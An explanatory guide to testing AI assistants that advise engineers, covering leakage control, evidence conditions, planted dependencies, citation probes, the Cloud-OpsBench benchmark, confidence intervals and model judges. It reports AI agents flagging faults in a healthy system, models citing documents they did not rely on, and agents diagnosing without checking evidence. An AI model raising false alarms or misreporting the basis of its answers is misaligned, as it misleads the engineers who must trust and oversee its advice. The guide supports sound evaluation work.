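Good questions come from closed incidents, completed migrations and rejected design changes where a test, a measurement or a successful fix later established the answer. A closed ticket isn't enough, because its diagnosis may be wrong. The 40 questions should resemble what engineers will ask, and some should have a reassuring answer, such as "this change is safe". Otherwise a model that always warns of danger will score well. In the Causely experiment, agents reported faults in a healthy shop, an error that a test containing only real faults would miss.

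The team then has to restore the material to its state before anyone knew the answer. Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026), in *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, did this for 12 incidents involving Volvo's driverless haulage trucks. They gave their models the ticket, the vehicle's recording and the code from just before the fix.

In most companies the answer will also appear in several other places, such as the message attached to the fix, the incident review and a wiki page corrected afterwards. The cut-off date therefore has to apply to every store and tool the model can use. Searching the remaining material for the ticket number and distinctive words from the fix will find some of the copies that the cut-off leaves in.

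Leaks can also be hard to recognise. When Tran and colleagues removed sentences that gave away the cause or fix from published incident reports, two people annotated each report separately. Their agreement on the summary, cause and fix, measured by Cohen's kappa, was about 0.9 for Microsoft's and Google's reports. It was only 0.63 to 0.64 for GitHub's and Atlassian's, so a single reader could easily miss a clue in reports like those.

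Tickets often include the reporter's own theory of the fault. Seegers and colleagues' system removed the theory from the description and gave it to only one of several analyst agents. In one incident, a simpler agent that saw a misleading theory followed it. In another, only the analyst that had the theory produced a fully correct explanation. Deleting all the theories would make the test cleaner but less realistic, so a team could leave them in and record which ones were right.

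### The five conditions

The earlier question was whether the checkout service can safely wait 10 seconds for a reply instead of 2. The answer is no, because three attempts could take 30 seconds and the gateway cuts off requests after 15. The gateway's settings file is the deciding document.

| Condition | What the model receives | What a good answer looks like |
|---|---|---|
| No internal material | Only the question | Says it can't tell, and asks for the retry settings and any limits on the whole request |
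| Missing document | Checkout code and pricing metrics, but not the gateway's settings | Reports that replies usually arrive in time, and asks what else limits the request |
| Sufficient material | The same, plus the gateway's settings | Says no, shows the calculation and cites the settings |
| Distractors | The same, plus pages about time limits in other services | Gives the same answer for the same reason |
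| Outdated document | Sufficient material, plus an old wiki page that gives the gateway's limit as 60 seconds | Gives the same answer, points out the conflict and explains why the settings are better evidence |

The run with no internal material also helps find leaks. If the model mentions a 15-second limit in that run, it has probably seen the answer somewhere. A bare "no" could be a lucky guess, so the team should always ask the model for a reason.

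The missing-document condition is the hardest to build because the remaining files may still be enough to answer the question. Two engineers who don't know the answer should try to work it out from those files. If either succeeds, the model would be right to answer too. The same engineers can also check that the material meant to be sufficient is enough to answer the question.

Random pages make poor distractors because a model can easily ignore them. Setiawan used the highest-ranked search results that didn't contain the answer, and a company can do the same with its own search tool. The order of the documents should also vary, so that the one that decides the answer isn't always first or last.

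In Setiawan's misleading condition, only abstaining counted as correct. In this test, the context also includes the current settings, so the model has enough information to resolve the conflict. Asking an engineer which source is current is therefore a fault, but a smaller one than following the old page, because asking takes a minute and following the old page could cause an outage.

The best outdated documents are real ones from the wiki's page history, because invented ones are often faulty. Setiawan checked 200 altered passages and found 26 broken, for instance because the replacement was the wrong kind of thing. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026), three people checked each of 100 altered pieces of evidence, and 88% were judged to match their intended label. At those rates, about five of a team's 40 altered documents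 would be faulty, so somebody has to read them all.

If the model normally searches for its own material, the team should run the sufficient condition twice, once with the documents pasted in and once with search. A model that succeeds only with pasted documents has a retrieval problem.

### Planted dependencies

These conditions don't show whether a model looks beyond the obvious files. To test that, the team can plant a dependency in a copy of its system:

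1. Add something that depends on the part in question but that the request won't mention, such as a monthly finance program that reads the date from the third column of an exported order file.
2. Make the change that the model will have to assess, such as adding a new first column to the file, and confirm that the finance program breaks.
3. Check that the model's tools can reach the finance program's code.
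4. Undo the change, then ask the model whether it would be safe.
5. Ask the same question in a copy without the finance program.

An answer should get credit only if it names the finance program and explains how it would break. Advice to "check anything that uses this file" would apply equally to both copies, so it doesn't show that the model found anything.

It is worth confirming that a planted fault breaks something, because some don't. *Cloud-OpsBench*, a benchmark for diagnostic agents, planned 800 faults and rejected 46 that produced no stable or diagnosable symptoms. Blocking new programs from one machine, for example, may have no effect if the system starts them on another.

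### Reversed and removed evidence

Another test is to change one fact and check whether the model's conclusion changes. If the team raises the gateway's limit from 15 seconds to 60 everywhere it appears, three 10-second attempts will fit within it, and the model should drop its objection. As a control, the team rewords the original file without changing its meaning, and the model's answer should stay the same.

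*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) reports both kinds of test for an agent trained to seek out evidence. The agent responded correctly to 92.21% of the rewordings, but averaged only 69.36% across four kinds of edit that changed the meaning. A model that ignored every edit would pass all the rewording tests, so the lower figure is a better measure of whether the agent was using its evidence. In one case, the text said that Mara Lin had founded a museum and was born in Bellhaven. When the researchers deleted her birthplace, the agent correctly replied that the evidence identified the founder but not where she was born.

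The team can also delete whatever document the model cited and ask again. (Riddell and colleagues withheld a whole kind of alert at a time, which shows what models use in general but not whether one piece of advice depends on its source.) Without the gateway's settings, the model should ask for them or become less certain. If it gives the same advice with the same confidence, another document may contain the same fact. If none does, the model was probably relying on general knowledge or guessing, not using the document it cited.

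A model can cite a document that supports its claim without having used that document. *CUE-R* (2026) cites earlier research in which up to 57% of citations were unfaithful, meaning the model had not relied on the cited document. This does no harm while the document and the advice agree, but the model may give the same advice after the document changes.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested a model's citations by copying words from its answer into a different document. The 7-billion-parameter model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about him. The researchers pasted four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead. Its citations switched in this way for 9.1% to 14.8%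 of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages.

Khan and Bhuyan count these as unfaithful citations, which may be too strong. The pasted words give the cartoon summary a little real support for the claim, so the result shows how easily matching words lead a model to cite a text, but not that the original citation was false.

Their experiment also shows why every probe needs an unedited comparison. In one variant, they pasted the words into a passage that the model had already cited for a different sentence. The model then cited that passage in 79% to 90% of cases. This is not evidence that the pasted words caused the citations, because the researchers had selected only passages that the model cited without them.

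Answers also vary when the prompt stays the same, so the team should run the original prompt more than once. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* compared a forecasting model's output before and after removing individual news articles from its context. Over 1,303 removals, the change in the forecast was only weakly related to the change in the model's written reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.215. Whether the recommendation changes is therefore a better test than whether the explanation changes, since a rewritten explanation may mean very little.

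### The scoring sheet

The team should record five scores separately. A single total would let good citations make up for a missed dependency.

| Score | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Correctness | Share of answers that match the known answer and give the right reason |
| Support | Share of claims that a source establishes, including unstated assumptions behind the advice |
| Dependencies | Known dependencies found, divided by all known dependencies, with a separate count of false ones |
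| Abstention | Share of questions where the model abstains, counted separately for insufficient and sufficient material |
| Confidence on wrong answers | Mean stated confidence on wrong answers, plus a list of the most confident ones |

Abstention needs two figures because a model that always abstains would be perfect in the first two conditions and useless in the rest. Here are some invented results for one assistant:

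| Condition | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No internal material | 3 | 4 | 33 |
| Missing document | 5 | 14 | 21 |
| Sufficient material | 34 | 4 | 2 |
| Distractors | 33 | 4 | 3 |
| Outdated document | 24 | 10 | 6 |

The assistant gave a definite answer to 19 questions for which the document that determines the answer was missing. All 19 count as failures to abstain, including the five it happened to get right.

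With the outdated document, it was wrong on 10 of 40 questions, or 25%. Another 40 questions of the same kind would probably give a somewhat different figure. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of underlying failure rates that fit the result. Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of questions, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

interval = [p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

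With p = 0.25 and n = 40, the interval is (0.298 ± 0.143) / 1.096, or about 14% to 40%. It accounts for random variation in which questions were sampled, but not for bias in how they were chosen.

Comparisons between conditions can be more precise because every condition uses the same questions. The assistant got 34 right with sufficient material and 24 with the outdated page added. Suppose it got 12 questions right only without the page and 2 right only with it. If the page made no difference, each of those 14 questions would be equally likely to fall into either group, and a split at least this uneven would occur only 1.3% of the time, so the page almost certainly made the assistant less accurate.

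Repeated runs don't count as new questions. If the team ran each question five times and got 50 wrong answers out of 200, the formula with n = 200 would give a much narrower interval, 20% to 31%. But the assistant may have gotten the same ten questions wrong every time, in which case the extra runs add no information about how it would handle other questions. The team should average the runs for each question and keep n at 40. The repeats still show how consistent the assistant is.

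The same problem affects support scores, because one answer can contain many claims. Khan and Bhuyan resampled whole questions because each answer had up to seven claims. For a test of 40 questions, this means drawing 40 at random, allowing repeats, and recalculating the score. After 2,000 draws, the middle 95% of the scores forms the interval. Questions about the same incident should also stay together in each draw.

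### A benchmark that scores the investigation

A scoring sheet like this one is used to grade the answer, but an agent can reach the right answer without checking it. *Cloud-OpsBench* therefore also scores what the agent looked at. It contains 754 faults of 57 types, from a wrong database password to a bug in the code, in an online shop with 11 services and a train-booking system with 41. Both run on Kubernetes, widely used software that starts, connects and restarts the programs behind a service.

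The researchers produced each fault in a live system, confirmed its effects, and stored the responses of 12 diagnostic tools. They stored an average of 599 responses per fault for the shop and 1,708 for the train system. An agent receives a description of the symptom and chooses which tools to call. The benchmark returns the stored responses, so every agent investigates the same incident. The agent then has to choose the faulty component and the type of fault from lists.

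For each fault, annotators also wrote down the facts that an investigation should establish. In one case, the shop's currency service received no requests because Kubernetes would send them only to copies of the program labelled "production", and the running copy lacked that label. The relevant facts are:

- A: the service has nowhere to send its requests.
- B: it accepts only copies with the "production" label.
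- C: the running copy doesn't have that label.
- D: a configuration file shows both the rule and the missing label.

complete evidence = A and (D or (B and C))

An agent that establishes only A and B gets partial credit. The coverage score averages the parts connected by "and" and takes the better of those connected by "or":

coverage = [1 + (1 + 0)/2] / 2 = 0.75

A second score, evidence closure, is 1 if the evidence is complete and 0 otherwise, so this agent would get 0. The table shows results for five of the 11 models in the main experiment.

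| Model | Shop: correct | Shop: complete evidence | Trains: correct | Trains: complete evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 78% | 65% | 53% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 73% | 57% | 63% | 51% |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 39% | 68% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66% | 64% | 62% | 15% |
| Qwen3-14B | 42% | 55% | 25% | 39% |

GPT-5 gave a correct diagnosis with incomplete evidence for 33.1% of the shop's faults and 29.4% of the train system's. In the shop, that was nearly half of all its correct diagnoses. Qwen3-14B more often collected complete evidence and still gave the wrong diagnosis, which happened for 21.7% of the shop's faults and 18.1% of the train system's. GPT-5 needs to check more before it answers, but more checking would do little for a model that misreads the evidence it collects.

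The averages also hide large differences between types of fault. In the train system, GPT-5 correctly diagnosed 88% of the faults the researchers classed as easy and 89% of the medium ones, but none of the hard ones. The hard faults were performance problems, such as network delays, in which every service could look healthy.

### Correct diagnoses with no credit for evidence

The researchers describe three correct diagnoses that scored 0 on evidence closure.

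| Correct diagnosis | What the agent saw | What it didn't check | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes was looking for the wrong label on the shipping service | No destination for requests, and a rule requiring the label "shipping_service" | The actual label, "shippingservice" | 0.75 |
| The login service was using the wrong database port | Refused connections at port 34001 | The port the database service exposes, 3306 | 0.75 |
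| The product catalogue's code contained an artificial delay | The time within which 90% of requests finish had risen from 2 to 4,004 milliseconds, with no relevant errors | The code, which contains a three-second pause | 0.33 |

The third case is worse than the first two. The first two agents had strong clues and could have confirmed their diagnoses with one more query each. The third had much weaker grounds, because a slow network or an overloaded machine can also cause delays without errors. The researchers defend the strict score by arguing that engineers should see the fault itself before they try to fix it. That standard is reasonable for repairs, but it gives a sound inference the same score as a lucky guess.

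They also audited 100 correct but incomplete investigations by three models. In 73, the agent had stopped at a log entry or event that pointed towards the fault. In 22, the evidence still fitted other faults, so these are the clearest lucky guesses. In the remaining five, the agent had found the cause by a valid route that the annotators had missed.

The researchers also read a selection of wrong diagnoses and put the failures into four overlapping groups, without estimating how common each one is:

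- **Evidence:** the agent misreads a useful result or gives it too little weight, for instance by ignoring an empty list of destinations.
- **Search:** it settles on the first plausible cause, or keeps running queries after it has seen decisive evidence.
- **Target:** it recognises the problem but blames the wrong part, such as the service that logged a database error instead of the database.
- **Tools:** it runs a faulty query and trusts the result. An agent that tests a connection on the wrong port gets a real error message, which it may then treat as a symptom of the incident.

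A team can use these groups to label the failures in its own test. The tool failures are easy to overlook because the misleading evidence is a real tool result and the agent reads it correctly.

The software around a model can matter as much as the model. With GLM-5.1 in the benchmark's standard loop of reasoning and tool calls, 38% of investigations of the train system had complete evidence and 55% of diagnoses were correct. In Codex, the same model's figures were 81% and 67%. A company should therefore test the whole product its engineers will use, and retest it when it changes.

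GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 are no longer frontier models, so their rates are probably out of date. The benchmark also kept only faults whose required evidence was available to the agent. This makes the scoring fair, but it means abstaining is never the right answer. The no-material and missing-document conditions add cases where abstaining is correct.

### Artificial cases

Artificial cases have known answers and are less likely to leak, but they can be too tidy. Each fault in *Cloud-OpsBench* occurs alone, while real incidents may involve several faults and contradictory records. A planted program can also be easy to spot if it has an odd name or is the only file added last week.

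A team can limit these problems by giving planted files ordinary names and a plausible history, and by taking most of its questions from real incidents. For example, 30 of the 40 questions could be real and 10 artificial, with the two groups scored separately. If the assistant does much better on the artificial questions, its score on the real ones better predicts how it will perform at work.

### Model judges

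Forty questions under five conditions produce 200 answers, which two engineers can grade by hand. Many teams will still want a second model to do the grading, especially when they repeat the test. A model can grade well if it has a definite answer to compare with. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a model judged whether reported security flaws matched known ones. It agreed with two human annotators on 48 of 50 findings, and in the other two cases it wrongly rejected a match.

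Even a fairly accurate judge can distort the overall score. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a judge with people who graded answers to legal questions using the official answers:

| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge and the people agreed on 88.3% of the answers, but the judge put the model's accuracy at 62.1% and the people put it at 72.0%. The judge rejected 15% of the correct answers (10.8 out of 72.0) and passed about 3% of the wrong ones (0.9 out of 28.0). Once a team has measured these two rates on a hand-graded sample, it can correct later scores:

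true share correct = (judge's share − false pass rate) / (1 − false fail rate − false pass rate)

If this judge marked 50% of a new batch as correct, the true share would be about (0.50 − 0.03) / (1 − 0.15 − 0.03), or 57%. The correction works only if the new answers resemble the hand-graded ones, and a small hand-graded sample leaves both error rates uncertain.

Model judges are less reliable when they assess the quality of an argument. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) gave GPT-4o the correct analysis and the marking criteria for a Polish legal exam and had it grade models' attempts. GPT-4o gave higher scores than the official examining committee did and missed many of the legal and logical weaknesses the committee had found. A similar judge might accept a fluent diagnosis with a gap in its reasoning.

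Agreement between model judges doesn't solve this, because they may all miss the same things. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three model judges and three people scored how comprehensive an analysis was. The models agreed with each other much more than the people did (0.41 against 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement), but each model's scores correlated only 0.16 to 0.33 with the people's average. The paper concludes that the models shared a pattern that wasn't human judgment. However, the people barely agreed with one another, so their average was an unreliable standard, and even a perfect judge might not have matched it closely.

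The choice of criterion may matter more than the choice of judge. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) found this when it tested four models as judges, and also found that overall statistics hid much greater inconsistency on individual documents. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), model judges rated explanations of software failures. They mostly agreed with 12 people about causes and recommended actions, but agreed less about whether an explanation was brief enough. That is encouraging for engineering tests, although the comparison covered only 24 explanations.

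People can disagree about causes too. For each of the 12 truck incidents, Seegers and colleagues asked two experts whether any of their system's three best explanations was acceptable. One expert accepted an explanation in 9 cases and the other in 4, and two model judges didn't resolve the difference. It was easier to score whether the system had named the faulty file, which it had in 10 cases.

A team can avoid much of this trouble by asking the judge narrow questions instead of "is this a good diagnosis?" For example, it can ask whether the answer names the gateway and whether it says that three attempts can exceed the limit. The judge should have the known answer and should be a different model from the one it grades, as in Riddell and colleagues' experiment. Engineers should grade at least 50 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. They should also review every answer that recommends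 a risky action and that the judge passes. Automatic scores based on shared wording should not replace these checks, because Riddell and colleagues point out that such scores can hide a partly wrong diagnosis.

### Deciding what the model may advise on

Before it sees the scores, the team should set a limit on the failure rate it will accept, because it's tempting to excuse failures afterwards. The limit should depend on how much harm a wrong answer would do, and the team should compare that limit with the upper end of the interval. For the invented assistant with an outdated document, the team should therefore plan for a failure rate of 40% rather than 25%.

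Each weak score points to a different check:

| Weak result | Check before anyone acts |
|---|---|
| Answers when the deciding document is missing | An engineer lists what would settle the question and confirms that the model had it |
| Follows the outdated document | Compare the advice with the current settings or code |
| Misses planted dependencies | Run the tests of connected systems and ask the teams that own them |
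| Keeps its advice when the cited evidence disappears | Confirm the advice from a source the engineer has chosen |
| Is as confident when wrong as when right | Review all answers, whatever confidence the model states |

Based on these results, the invented assistant could answer questions about where a setting is or what a piece of code does, since an engineer can confirm these answers in a minute. It could also suggest causes during an outage, as long as someone checks them before making a change. Engineers would need to check any advice it takes from the wiki against the live system, because it so often gave wrong answers based on outdated pages.

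A perfect score on 40 questions would not justify letting the model delete data without a check, because the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate would still run from 0% to about 9%. Bringing the upper end below 1% would take about 380 questions without a failure. It is much less work to have a person or a reliable test check the model's advice before any action that can't be undone.

The same arithmetic applies when the team sets permissions for one kind of question. If only 10 of the 40 questions concern database changes and the assistant gets one of them wrong, the interval for its error rate on that group is about 2% to 40%. This is too wide to show whether the assistant is reliable on database changes, so the team should keep the check on them until it has asked many more questions of that kind.
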